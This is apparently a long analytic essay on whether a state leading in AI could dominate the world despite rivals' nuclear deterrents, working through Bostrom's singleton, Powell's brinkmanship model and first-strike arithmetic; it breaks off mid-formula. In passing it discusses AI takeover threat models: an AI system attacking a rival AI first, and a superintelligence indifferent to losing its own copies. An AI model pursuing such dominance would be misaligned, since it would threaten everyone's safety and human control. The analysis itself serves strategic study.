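# Whether a Dominant Power Can Survive Challenges from Rivals with Nuclear or Other Deterrents

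## What a singleton is and why nuclear-armed rivals are an objection to it

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) wrote that this agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. One way this could happen, he wrote, is that a state or project gets so far ahead in a technology such as artificial intelligence (AI) that it can stop everyone else from catching up.

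The obvious objection to that route is that several states have nuclear weapons. A country far behind in wealth, science and conventional arms can still destroy the leader's cities, and it has strong reasons to threaten to do so, both while the leader is pulling ahead and afterwards. Such threats might make dominance unstable or incomplete, or only delay it.

Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to have final authority over the world but allows it to take many forms. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligence (an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) that nobody else could threaten or thwart. Even a moral code could qualify, if it spread everywhere and people enforced it on one another well enough to coordinate the whole world. A singleton can also be diverse internally; Bostrom compared it to a liberal democracy full of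 people pursuing their own aims. A world government on Earth would not count, however, if independent space colonies lay within its reach. By the same reasoning, a government that ruled every country but one would not count if the last country could successfully resist it.

A singleton that all the major powers agreed to form would not have to overcome anyone's arsenal, so the objection applies only to one formed without such agreement. Bostrom noted the costs and risks of one nation trying to create a singleton by force while its opponents still have significant powers.

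### From a lead to sole control

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. This is a high standard. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, and may require a position that no present or future attack could break.

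A lead would turn into sole control mostly through timing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with two AI systems, in which the first attacks as soon as it can and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The first ends up alone if its attack takes less time to prepare than the second's lag and defence time added together. For example, if an attack takes six weeks, the second system started four weeks late and a defence takes three, the attacker wins by a week. In the simplest version, an attack on an undefended opponent always works and the attacker loses nothing. Nuclear weapons challenge both the model's timing and its assumption that the attacker loses nothing, since a rival's arsenal exists before the race begins and the rival may still be able to fire it after losing.

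A power that has a decisive strategic advantage may also choose not to use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, lists three reasons why human governments might hold back, as the United States did during its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s. States rarely gamble all their territory for a little more, a ruling coalition has to worry about splitting, and the loss of life and money may be appalling. A single coherent AI might have none of these worries, or much weaker ones. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* defines an actor as having the advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. That definition is sensible for ranking weapons by how likely anyone is to use them. For this report's question,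 it seems better to treat ability and will separately, because a rival has to fear what the leader could do under its next government as well as its current one.

### Deterrence and the ways around it

Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from acting, either by making success look doubtful or by making the penalty outweigh the gain. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained that nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate with devastating force. The number of weapons that would survive an attack matters far more than the number a country owns. The United States therefore spreads its weapons across underground silos, bombers and submarines. Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks that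 move between hiding places, while Britain relies on submarines alone. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses even one submarine has probably gained nothing worthwhile.

In 1964 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that 400 surviving weapons would be enough for retaliation. Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age* reports that the standard behind this number was the ability to destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. When each of two sides can do this sort of damage to the other after being hit first, there is mutually assured destruction, or MAD, and starting a nuclear war is suicidal for both.

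A leader who wants to escape MAD has to take away the rival's second strike. Lalwani described three ways to do it:

- destroy the whole arsenal at once, in what strategists call a splendid first strike;
- disable the networks through which leaders order a launch;
- build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fires back.

The first of these is a pure disarming strike. Strategists call attacks on military targets, including nuclear forces, "counterforce", and attacks on cities and industry "countervalue". The Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023) warns against equating counterforce with disarming, since a state might hit military targets to punish or coerce, with no hope of disarming its opponent. Pimpale adds less direct ways to escape MAD. A leading state could build shelters that let its population survive the retaliation,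 or could face a government that everyone expects not to retaliate. He argues more generally that a decisive strategic advantage has to break at least one of the conditions on which MAD depends. Otherwise retaliation deters its use, as it deters any other first strike.

Strategists disagree about how much of a rival's nuclear arsenal the leader must be able to eliminate. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that removing 90 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would mean little, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the United States. American policy has long leaned towards damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, the objection to a singleton weakens gradually as the leader's weapons improve, whereas on the academics' view it survives almost any improvement short of perfection.

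Compellence is the use of threats to make an opponent change what it is doing, whereas deterrence only keeps the opponent from starting something. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) rejects the claim, made by some strategists who argue for a larger or better American arsenal, that superiority in weapons would let a leading state compel a nuclear-armed rival. Such compellence might fail because, in Winter-Levy's account of the conventional theory, contests between nuclear powers depend less on who is stronger than on who will run the greater risk, and a state will run very large risks over its territory or the survival of its regime. He gave the example of the United States and South Korea, which have a combined economic advantage over North Korea of about a thousandfold but can make it do very little that it strongly opposes.

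This matters a great deal for Bostrom's second power, because setting a country's taxes or redrawing its borders is compellence on the issues where compellence is hardest. A state could be secure from attack by everyone on Earth and still be unable to do either.

### The argument in steps

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) nearly state the objection in full. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They argue that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, and that if AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take dangerous steps to preserve it. The premises of the objection are roughly as follows.

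1. Rivals stand to lose a great deal under a hegemon, perhaps including their sovereignty.
2. Rivals can impose costs that the leader finds unacceptable, even after the leader has done its best to disarm them.
3. Rivals will therefore resist, and will use the threat of those costs to do so.
4. So the leader's dominance is either unstable, because it provokes a war, or incomplete, because the leader backs off.

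The first premise is plausible but not certain. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a state with the only working nuclear arsenal might demand tribute or annex large parts of the globe. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes losing the AI race as "guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty", but concludes that states will keep racing however high the risk of catastrophe. Winter-Levy is more doubtful, observing that governments know what a nuclear war would look like but know much less about life in a world where somebody else has won at AI, or whether it would be so bad. A good deal must depend on the hegemon, since a federation that offered its rivals votes and left their institutions alone would give them less reason to risk their cities than a conqueror would.

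The second premise depends partly on hardware and partly on what the leader values. A commenter on the online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that an AI with copies of itself in many places might accept losing 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy lost everything and the remainder could rebuild. Threats against cities would hardly deter such a leader, though they would work much better against an elected government. The rival's deterrent also need not be nuclear. The same essay mentions engineered pathogens as a last resort for a desperate state.

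The third claim also assumes that the leader believes the threat. Goldstein and Salib point out that the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because Americans had too little at stake to justify the risk of a Russian counterstrike. A nuclear arsenal protects a rival's own territory well but its interests elsewhere rather badly. The objection is therefore strong against a leader who wants to govern everyone, but much weaker against one who only wants to win every dispute outside the rival's borders.

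The argument also has a gap, because its conclusion requires the second premise to stay true as the leader's technology improves. An argument that the premise is true today does not show that the leader's dominance will remain incomplete.

### Resistance before the lead is secure and resistance afterwards

A rival can resist at two quite different moments, and the objection could succeed at one and fail at the other.

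Before the leader's advantage is secure, a rival can try to stop it by threatening war, sabotaging its AI projects or launching a preventive attack, meaning one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. An article in *TIME*, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, predicts that rivals "would not stand idly by" if an American monopoly on power were imminent, and calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the same forecast, in which states fear for their survival and attack one another's data centres, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with missiles. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, adds that such measures work only if the rival takes them early, since after a certain point the leader has already trained the systems that matter. The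 rival may not notice in time. Satellites can detect a new missile shield being built, but as Winter-Levy pointed out, a sudden improvement in how one side's computers analyse the intelligence it already collects might be invisible from outside.

Afterwards the rival only has to make an invasion or an ultimatum too dangerous, not stop the leader's research. This is ordinary deterrence, whereas demanding that the leader abandon a project already under way is closer to compellence. The later task therefore looks easier, provided that the arsenal still works. A rival that doubted its arsenal could authorise more officers to launch, or install a "dead hand" that fires automatically. Goldstein and Salib mention an even more desperate option, in which a weak state threatens to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter. Missile defence would not help against that. All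 of these measures make an accidental war more likely, so a rival could deter the leader and still leave both of them in greater danger.

### Four outcomes and a test

The conclusion that dominance is "unstable or incomplete" is too vague to check against evidence. A more precise account would separate four outcomes: a full singleton, a weakly multipolar order (one power far exceeds the rest, but at least one other can still refuse its demands on vital matters), dominance that ends in war, and dominance that is only delayed. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the leader can remove the rival's arsenal, dictate the rival's domestic policy, or only limit what the rival does abroad.

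| Outcome | Remove the arsenal? | Dictate domestic policy? | Limit conduct abroad? | Which of Bostrom's powers is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full singleton | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Weakly multipolar order | No | No | Yes, largely | The first; the second stops at the rival's border |
| Dominance that ends in war | Not without a ruinous war | Perhaps for a while | Until the war | The first; the war may destroy the second as well |
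| Dominance only delayed | Not yet | Not yet | Yes, increasingly | Both at first, neither in the end |

"Removing" a rival's deterrent has to cover more than physically destroying its weapons. A leader that could reliably intercept every missile and every smuggled bomb would also have removed the deterrent, even if the weapons were left intact. The same would be true if the rival gave up its weapons by treaty and the leader could prevent it from rebuilding them.

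The first two questions can have different answers. A rival that depended on the leader for food or computing power might take instructions on its domestic policy while keeping its warheads. The leader might then look like a singleton from day to day, but it would not be one. It would have something like Bostrom's second power without the first, and only for as long as the rival's government preferred obedience to a confrontation.

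Goldstein and Salib expect the weakly multipolar order if deterrence holds. The loser of the AI race gives up the power to police the globe but can still defend its own territory. They do not describe this world as peaceful, since the winner could start proxy wars elsewhere with little to fear. In the third outcome, either the leader tries to destroy the rival's arsenal and misjudges how much will survive, or the rival strikes first. A war that wrecks the leader is a threat that a singleton, by definition, could have prevented. If the leader instead won with bearable losses and disarmed the rival, the result would be a full singleton established by violence.

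Delay is the hardest of the four to recognise, because at first the answers are the same as for a weakly multipolar order. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues for delay, on the grounds that arsenals give a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to build better AI and weapons that are harder to destroy. The essay predicts that China will manage this and that Russia, with a huge arsenal but almost no capacity to compete in AI, will eventually fail. A single look at the balance of forces could not settle whether that is right. One would have to ask the first question again every few years, to see whether the part of the rival's arsenal that could survive an attack and reach its targets was holding steady or shrinking.

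## Models of bargaining between a dominant state and a nuclear-armed rival

Even if a rival's arsenal could survive an attack, firing it at the dominant state would normally lead to the rival's own destruction. Formal models of nuclear bargaining analyze what a state can still gain from having such weapons. Roughly, it can gain a great deal when its survival is at stake and much less otherwise.

### Hurting an enemy without defeating its army

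In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from the power to hurt. A state uses brute force to take what it wants or keep what it has, and its success depends on its strength relative to the enemy's. It uses the power to hurt to make others hand things over or leave things alone, by threatening pain they can avoid by complying. Two countries' abilities to burn each other's cities do not cancel out in the way that equally strong armies may.

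For most of history, an army had to win before it could do decisive harm to the enemy's people. In the First World War, the Germans could not coerce French civilians until they had beaten the Allied troops, and a defeated country could not do comparable harm to its conqueror. Schelling wrote that nuclear weapons make it possible to do "monstrous violence to the enemy without first achieving ...", so a nuclear-armed state can destroy its opponent's cities even after losing every battle.

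Schelling argued that nuclear arms favour whoever shoots first if a surprise attack can eliminate the enemy's weapons. He compared this to two gunfighters in a Western town, who can each kill the other, though usually only the slower one dies.

Schelling's distinction between brute force and coercion also applies to Bostrom's two powers. He observed that brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration. A dominant state could use it to destroy a rival's missiles, but collecting the rival's taxes would require cooperation. After disarming the rival, the dominant state would therefore still have to govern it largely by threats, although the rival could no longer make nuclear threats in return.

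### Powell's brinkmanship model

Under mutually assured destruction, neither state can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose. Robert Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, used Schelling's idea of "threats that leave something to chance" to explain how a state can still use its arsenal to pressure the other. A state that would never choose nuclear war can still enter a crisis or limited war that might turn nuclear by accident or through loss of control. Both sides share that risk, and each hopes the other will find it intolerable first.

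In the simplest version of Powell's model, the risk grows for as long as the crisis lasts. Each state decides how long to hold on, which amounts to deciding how much risk to accept. The crisis ends when one of them backs down or when events get out of control. A state gains w if it prevails, loses s if it submits and loses d if there is a nuclear disaster. Suppose it could be sure of prevailing by running a risk r. It would do so if

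(1 − r)w − rd ≥ −s.

Solving for the largest acceptable r gives the state's resolve:

R = (w + s) / (w + d).

A state that would gain 4 by winning, lose 1 by yielding and lose 100 in a nuclear war has a resolve of 5/104, or about 5 per cent. Resolve rises with the stakes and falls with the damage the state expects to suffer. The number of tanks or warheads on each side can affect resolve only by changing what the state would gain by winning, lose by yielding or lose in a nuclear war.

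Powell compared this contest to an unusual auction. Each state bids in risk, the higher bidder wins, and both of them pay the lower bid. If one state would go as far as 8 per cent and the other quits at 3 per cent, the more determined state wins, but both have run a 3 per cent chance of disaster. (Economists would call it an all-pay, second-price auction.)

Crises therefore do not occur when both states know which of them is more resolute, even if neither knows the other's exact resolve. The less resolute state cannot win and would be worse off for trying, so it gives way at the outset.

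Crises arise because each state has private information about its own resolve and can only guess at its opponent's. If each thinks it is probably the more determined one, both may escalate. As the crisis continues, each learns that the other is more determined than it had supposed. Neither runs as much risk as its resolve would allow, because a little more risk only somewhat improves the chance that the other side will quit. In Powell's baseline case, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. The danger is greatest when the balance of resolve is hard to judge, and small when the opponent is very probably weak-willed or very probably determined.

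In this model too, a state does better if its opponent believes it is highly resolute, whether or not the belief is correct. A weak state therefore has an incentive to appear more resolute than it is.

### A dominant state against a smaller one

Powell then applied the model to a confrontation between the United States and a small nuclear power. The game has three stages:

1. The United States decides whether to intervene against the smaller state. If it stays out, it bears the cost of submitting.
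2. If the United States intervenes, the smaller state decides whether to back down or resist.
3. If the smaller state resists, the two fight a conventional conflict that generates nuclear risk, and each decides how far to let the risk rise.

Each state gives way before any bidding if its resolve is below a critical level. If the smaller state resists, the United States can therefore infer that the smaller state's resolve is above its critical level. Powell assumed that the United States would lose 1 per cent as much from the conventional fighting as from a nuclear disaster, and the smaller state 10 per cent as much. The model thus accounts for the United States' military advantage, but that advantage does not decide the contest.

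Powell concluded that when the survival of the smaller state's government is at stake, the balance of resolve will in most cases clearly favour that government. It will run greater risks to stay in power than the United States will run to depose it, so the United States will generally not try. On other issues the balance may be unclear, and the more determined the rival appears, the less likely the United States is to intervene. The rival needs only a few nuclear weapons to deter the United States in this way. Powell cites the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, who said during the Cold War that a decision leading to even one bomb on one city would be a "catastrophic blunder".

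James Fearon applied the same reasoning to AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He compared serious conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful party tends to win even if it cares less about the result. He argued that nuclear weapons turned these conflicts into auctions, in which states bid by running a higher risk of nuclear war or by accepting limited nuclear damage, and the side losing on the battlefield can still raise the bid. Fearon concluded that even massive economic growth from AGI would give a country no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed adversary, in the sense of being able to take its territory. He allowed that it might help to win marginal territory, depending on how much each side cared.

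The comparison is a good one, but strength can still affect an auction by changing what the bidders stand to lose. Powell's treatment of missile defence shows how. If a defence has effectiveness e, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, the leader's expected damage from an attack falls from d to (1 − e)d. The leader then behaves as though its resolve were

R(e) = (w + s) / [w + (1 − e)d].

For example, suppose each side would lose 100 units in a nuclear war, the leader would lose 1 by backing down, and the rival gains nothing by keeping what it already has.

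| Leader's demand | Leader's gain | Rival's loss | Rival's resolve | Leader's resolve, no defence | With a 50% defence | With a 90% defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon a distant client state | 4 | 3 | 3% | 5% | 9% | 36% |
| Let the leader write the tax laws | 6 | 30 | 30% | 7% | 13% | 44% |
| Disarm and accept a new government | 15 | 95 | 95% | 14% | 25% | 64% |

If both sides know these figures, the side with the higher resolve gets its way without a crisis. The leader wins the dispute over the client state even with no defence, and a defence that works half the time gains it nothing more. At 90 per cent it can also dictate the tax laws, but disarming the rival would take about 98 per cent. At 99 per cent in this example, the remaining damage would be no worse for the leader than backing down, so its resolve reaches 100 per cent and nuclear threats no longer work on it.

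Different payoffs would move these crossing points, but the general pattern matches what Powell found. Defences have little effect on either side's behaviour until they are very good, and they can make war more likely as they improve. In the tax dispute, the two sides are evenly matched when the defence stops about 83 per cent of the damage, and around that point neither could be confident of outlasting the other. Powell considered a rival that the United States believes to be highly resolute, and found that the probability of a nuclear attack rises as the defence improves and falls only when the defence becomes very effective. The defence has to be virtually flawless before an attack becomes less likely than it would have been with no defence. Neither side in the model is overconfident; the leader presses harder because it has less to lose. A leader whose technology is steadily improving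 could therefore face greater danger before it becomes more secure.

A memo published by the Stanton Foundation makes a related amendment for offensive weapons, arguing that a state will take more risk in a crisis if its arsenal is larger than its opponent's. This would fit Powell's formula if the larger arsenal reduced the damage the state expected to suffer.

### Why small demands are hard to resist

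A state that deliberately launches a nuclear attack on an opponent certain to retaliate runs a 100 per cent risk of nuclear disaster. In Powell's formula, a state has enough resolve to accept that risk only if s is at least as large as d, meaning that submitting is at least as bad as nuclear disaster. The rival in the table would accept a risk of at most 3 per cent to keep its client state. If it threatened to destroy the leader's cities and perish in the process, the leader would have good reason not to believe it. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Peter Schram (2025) states the general rule that, unless it faces an existential threat, no state would intentionally launch a strategic nuclear strike against an opponent that can credibly strike back.

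A rival's threats are most credible when it is defending its own territory. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling remarked that no one seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether they would defend France. He tentatively suggested that the national border roughly separates the threats people believe without being told from those a country must work to make credible. He wrote that if the United States could somehow convince the Soviet Union that it would start a general war over any minor infraction, it could set whatever rules it liked. But he thought the Soviets would expect the Americans to reconsider and find a way to give them "one more chance".

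States can make such threats more believable by making retreat impossible or arranging for retaliation to happen automatically. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". A state can also make its threats more believable by seeming irrational. Schelling's example was a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who walks safely past the London police with nitroglycerin in his pocket because they believe he would blow himself up. Schelling doubted that a government obliged to look responsible could keep up such an appearance for long. A desperate dictatorship may find it easier, which gives such a rival some protection on lesser issues.

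The dominant state can counter by acting first and leaving the next dangerous decision to the rival. If it quickly occupies a disputed island, the rival must either accept the loss or start a fight that could escalate. Schelling borrowed the legal phrase "last clear chance" for this situation, in which both sides badly want to avoid a collision and the advantage often goes to the side that has made the other the only one still able to prevent it.

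A leader might then hope to reach full control through a long series of small demands. Ten demands that each took 3 from the rival would add up to a loss of 30, which the rival would resist strongly if it came all at once. But Schelling pointed out that coercion requires an assurance as well as a threat, because the victim has to believe that complying will spare it. Each new demand makes that assurance harder to believe. A rival that expected nine more demands after the first might treat the first as a loss of 30 and accept a risk of 30 per cent to refuse it.

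Even so, the rival could reasonably concede the first few demands and resist later ones, provided that it would still be able to. But a demand that weakened its deterrent, such as keeping its submarines in port or admitting inspectors who would learn where its missiles are, might look modest and still reduce what the leader stood to lose in every later dispute. The models suggest that a sensible rival would resist such demands almost as strongly as an invasion.

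### What conventional strength adds

In Powell's 2003 model, the leader cannot choose how much force to use. Powell added that choice in a 2012 Saltzman Institute lecture, *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power*, and developed it further in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015). In the revised model, a challenger that uses more military power is more likely to win if the crisis stays under control, but also makes the crisis more likely to get out of control.

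If the challenger is known to be more resolute, it adds force until the extra chance of success no longer justifies the extra nuclear risk. If the defender is more resolute, the challenger uses little enough force that the defender cannot turn the crisis into a contest of risk-taking, which the defender would win. So the more likely the balance of resolve is to favour the defender, the less force the challenger uses. When the balance is uncertain, the challenger may use a great deal of force and both sides may run a high risk. Powell also found that a sharper trade-off between power and risk makes very violent conflict less likely and lower-level conflict more likely.

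*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that threats of limited conventional success can coerce nuclear-armed states in a crisis. One condition is that the challenger has a conventional option that can work without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. This argument describes fairly well how a dominant state might treat a nuclear-armed rival, with plenty of pressure at the margins and very little near the capital.

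Schram reaches a different conclusion about restraint, because he assumes that nuclear risk comes mainly from the length of a war. In his model, a conventional war between unequal armies ends quickly and leaves little time for accidents. Let q be the defender's chance of winning, n the rate at which a war turns nuclear, and α a constant that scales the rate at which wars end conventionally. The probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is then

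n / (n + α / [q(1 − q)]).

With α = 1 and n = 0.4, chosen only for illustration, this is about 9 per cent when the two sides are evenly matched. It falls below 2 per cent when one side has a 95 per cent chance of winning, and to 0.4 per cent when that chance is 99 per cent. A leader with overwhelming conventional superiority might therefore do better to use heavy force and end the fighting quickly. Schram gives the example of the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian revolution in 1956, which theories of restraint have trouble explaining.

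The two models conflict less than they seem to. Schram assumes that neither side considers the prize essential to its survival, and he leaves to future research the possibility that a more significant first strike brings more nuclear risk. A rapid advance on a nuclear-armed government's capital would violate that assumption and might well bring that added risk. His result is therefore most useful for wars over third countries, where it implies that the dominant state's position is considerably stronger.

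### When a disarming strike would pay

A leader that is tired of bargaining could try to destroy the rival's arsenal instead. Suppose that the attack succeeds with probability p and wins a prize worth V. If it fails, retaliation does damage D. The attack itself costs I in either case, and leaving the rival alone is worth zero. The attack pays only if

pV − (1 − p)D − I > 0,

and therefore only if

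V > [I + (1 − p)D] / p.

Suppose the damage from retaliation, D, is 1,000 and the attacker's loss from the attack itself, I, is 10. If the probability of success, p, is 0.5, the prize would have to exceed 1,020 to justify an attack, which is more than the damage from retaliation. The threshold is about 63 at p = 0.95 and about 20 at p = 0.99. If success were certain, it would be 10, equal to I.

If I and the loss from submitting are both zero, the condition reduces to 1 − p < V/(V + D), which is Powell's formula for resolve in different notation. A disarming strike is in effect a very large bid, in which the leader takes all its risk at once rather than gradually.

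The threshold drops by about two thirds between p = 0.95 and p = 0.99, so a prize of 40 would justify an attack at the higher figure but not at the lower one. Fearon considers a realistic test of such an operation infeasible, so the leader would have to tell the two values apart without one. Whether p could get that high depends on submarines, sensors and interceptors, and cannot be worked out from the formula. p is the probability that no devastating retaliation arrives, which is easy to confuse with the share of weapons destroyed. An attack that reliably destroys nine tenths of the weapons might have a p close to zero.

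V has to be measured against what the leader already has. A leader that gets its way almost everywhere outside the rival's borders gains less from a strike than one in a close contest, unless it highly values ruling the rival or fears what the rival may become.

Retaliation deters only because the leader can avoid it by not attacking. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race to AGI in which a catastrophe would fall on both competitors alike, whichever of them caused it. The cost of the catastrophe then cancels out when each competitor compares deploying with waiting, so making it larger does not slow the race. Nuclear retaliation is normally different, since it punishes the attacker for attacking. But it becomes more like Tan's case if the leader thinks it may suffer a nuclear strike anyway. Let x be the probability of damage D if the leader does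 nothing, and suppose that a successful attack removes this danger. The threshold becomes

V > [I + (1 − p − x)D] / p.

With p = 0.95 and x = 0.04, the required prize falls from 63 to about 21. This puts a nervous rival in a dilemma, because a dead hand or wider launch authority lowers p, which discourages the leader from attacking, but also raises x, which encourages it. The rival may also be tempted to attack preventively if it expects p to keep rising.

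### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

All these models assume that leaders weigh damage against gains, but scholars disagree about how. In *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, Kugler and Zagare (1990) describe Intriligator and Brito's classical model, in which each side has a limit on the damage it will accept and won't start a war that would exceed it. Deterrence is stable when each can inflict more than the other's limit. Kugler and Zagare object that leaders have historically sought marginal gains even when the absolute losses were massive. In their alternative, major war is most likely when the two sides are near parity, while a much stronger state can get what it wants because the weaker one yields.

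If that were true of nuclear powers, the objection to a singleton would be much weaker, since a leader that drew far enough ahead could expect obedience. The first-strike threshold supports part of Kugler and Zagare's case, because any level of damage would be acceptable for a large enough prize. But preponderance helps the leader only if it makes (1 − p)D small. Kugler and Zagare also draw much of their evidence from conventional wars, and they acknowledge that their claim can't be tested directly because the superpowers have never fought a nuclear war.

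The prediction that a clear balance of resolve prevents crises depends heavily on both governments being rational enough to see the same balance and act on it. A reckless rival could extend its protection to minor issues, but a dominant state that misjudged the rival could blunder into war even over the rival's survival, which the model predicts it would not threaten. Powell shows that fully rational states can also end up in a nuclear war when resolve is uncertain, so better judgement would not remove the danger entirely.

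His model covers a single crisis. If each crisis carried a 1.5 per cent risk, twenty independent crises would carry a total risk of about 26 per cent. States learn about one another, and relations between the United States and the Soviet Union became relatively stable after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so the real figure might be lower. Still, a leader that meant to rule for centuries could not safely depend on brinkmanship.

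Having more than one rival hurts the leader in some ways and may help it in others. If the leader tried to disarm two rivals at once, with an independent 95 per cent chance of success against each, its chance of disarming both would be only about 90 per cent. Even if attacking both cost no more in total than attacking one, the prize needed to justify the attack would roughly double, from 63 to 119. When the leader makes small demands, however, each rival might prefer that another take the risk of resisting, and the leader could then deal with them one at a time.

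The most important assumption is that the leader values its cities. If it were indifferent to losing them, it would have little reason to be deterred by any rival's arsenal, because as D approaches zero, the first-strike threshold approaches I/p, which is 20 at even odds in the example above.

### A veto on vital matters

In these models, the rival has something like a veto over its own conquest if the dominant state values its cities and has neither a nearly certain disarming strike nor a nearly perfect defence. The rival can refuse to disarm or to accept a new government, and it can probably refuse to let outsiders run its internal affairs. The result is a weakly multipolar order rather than a singleton.

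The rival is still weaker than the leader, and might lose its allies, markets and most of its influence while remaining safe at home. The third step of the objection, that rivals will resist by threatening nuclear harm, is therefore too broad. Rivals have good reason to resist demands that threaten their survival or their deterrent, but they would do better to give way on many other matters.

The models take the stakes as given, so they do not determine which interests are vital. A rival has an incentive to call as many of its interests vital as possible, and the dominant state has an incentive to doubt those claims. Trouble is most likely over places such as Taiwan, which Fearon lists with Berlin, Cuba and Kashmir as issues that states may care about enough to make nuclear war more likely. In a dispute over Taiwan, neither side could be sure which would accept the greater risk.

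## Models of attack or sabotage before the leader is secure

Powell's brinkmanship model describes a single crisis between two states whose strength stays constant throughout. A rival watching another state pull ahead in AI must also worry about whether the leader will keep a bargain once it is much stronger. A rival that doubts this may prefer to act while it still can, either by going to war or by damaging the leader's AI projects.

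### The commitment problem

War wastes lives and money, so two states that could foresee its result would both gain by agreeing to something like that result without fighting. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* argues that they sometimes fail to do so because nothing would hold a rising state to a promise not to exploit its future strength. A declining state that foresees this may attack first. Powell argued in 2006 that the same problem lies behind many kinds of war, and that bargaining breaks down when power shifts quickly and the shift is large compared with the losses from fighting. Some American officials argued for attacking the Soviet Union on similar grounds early in the Cold War.

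Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and each values a period at 0.9 times the one before. The present period then makes up a tenth of the prize's total value. If war began today, the rival would win the whole prize permanently with probability 0.4. From the next period on, the leader would have its new technology, and that probability would be 0.05. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. All payoffs here, including this loss, are averages per period.

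War now is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the rival. To prevent it, the leader could hand over the entire prize for the present period and promise further concessions. But from the next period it could get 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 by fighting, so it would never concede more than 0.15. Peace is therefore worth at most

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.235

to the rival, and it attacks. Even that figure is generous, because the rival would soon be too weak to gain anything by fighting and the leader would have no need to concede anything. Both sides would prefer a permanent division that gave the rival 0.35, since the leader would keep 0.65 and expects only 0.5 from a war today. The rival cannot rely on such a division, because one period later the leader could do better by tearing it up.

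Now suppose both sides have nuclear weapons and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.5. War today is worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 to the rival, while the worst outcome of peace in this example, losing the whole prize, gives it 0. The rival therefore does not attack, even if it expects to end up with nothing. So nuclear weapons also deter the preventive attack, and the leader's own arsenal protects it while it pulls ahead.

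A rival might think domination much worse than losing a prize. Suppose domination is worth −u in each period, and the rival could suffer it either by losing a war now or by waiting. Attacking is then worth 0.4 − 0.6u − 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.1 − 0.9u, so the rival attacks only if u is greater than about 0.67. If it thought waiting carried only a 50 per cent chance of domination, no value of u would justify the war, because war carries a 60 per cent chance. A preventive war against a nuclear-armed leader therefore makes sense only to a rival that regards domination as both terrible and very likely.

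A believable promise from the leader not to dominate its rivals would remove their motive for attack or sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war particularly plausible if a state's adversaries will not or cannot commit in advance to not using AGI to dominate it. IAPS mentions one possible commitment, in which the United States would design its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block anyone from building a system without that rule. A rival would have to verify that every system had the rule and that nobody could remove it. IAPS also doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint.

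### A race in which the loser cannot retaliate

Tan's model of the race to AGI, which first appeared in December 2025, is much less reassuring about how states behave when they fear falling behind. Two identical states each decide when to deploy an AGI worth V. Deploying it costs I. With probability π the system works as intended, and the state that deployed it gets a share 1 − S of its value while the other gets S. With probability 1 − π the system causes a catastrophe and each state loses D. Because π rises with the time spent on safety research, both states would be safer if they waited.

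A state would rather deploy first than let the other do so once V exceeds

I / [(1 − 2S)π].

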